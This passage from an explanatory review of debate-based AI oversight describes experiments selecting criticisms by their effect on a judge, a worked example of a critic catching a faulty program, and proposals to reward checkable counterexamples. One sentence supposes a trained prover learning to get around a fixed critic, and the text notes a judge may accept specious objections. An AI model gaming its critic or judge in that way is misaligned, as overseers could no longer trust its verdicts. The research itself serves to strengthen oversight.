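If training makes critics worse, developers could use an untrained critic. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tested this without training any models. For each of 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs, the researchers generated fifty solutions and fifty criticisms of each. They could then select the solutions that did best with the judge and, separately, the most damaging criticisms.

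Adding a critic helped, but choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. The estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small benefit. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary criticisms helped considerably, and the most damaging criticism usually added little beyond that.

Harsher selection did help on coding problems where the critic could find an input that broke the program. One program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, the program's formula gives 6. A weak criticism also gave 6 and reported no error, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59 per cent. A stronger criticism gave 4 as the right answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

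The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The critic had found an input on which the program failed, but the critic's own answer was also wrong. The judge, which had to reply with a single word, reached the right verdict but showed no sign of having checked the number. It might also have accepted an equally specific objection to a correct program.

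On another coding problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find an input that broke a faulty program. It listed supposed flaws and tried examples that the program handled correctly. Choosing more damaging criticisms made the selected solutions less accurate. Selecting criticisms by their effect on the judge brings out real errors only if the critic can find them.

In Google DeepMind's preliminary tests, by contrast, training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than training her with the judge alone, and the researchers concluded that Bob had to train alongside her. The two results may be compatible, because choosing the best of twenty solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than thousands of training steps do. A fixed critic might be good enough until Alice learns to get around it. Guan and Hou's results can't settle the question because their prover and estimator learned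 so little.

### Rewarding criticism that can be checked

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends rewarding critics for claims that the judge can test, such as a small counterexample, rather than for disagreement in general. A critic should also state which premise, if false, would change the verdict. The paper suggests trying the critic on a small set of questions with known answers before using that critic in training. Developers could use the same questions to compare how often right and wrong answers win, and repeat the comparison during training as the critic changes.

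In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic, Bob, while Alice stayed fixed. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that Bob's arguments too rarely changed them.
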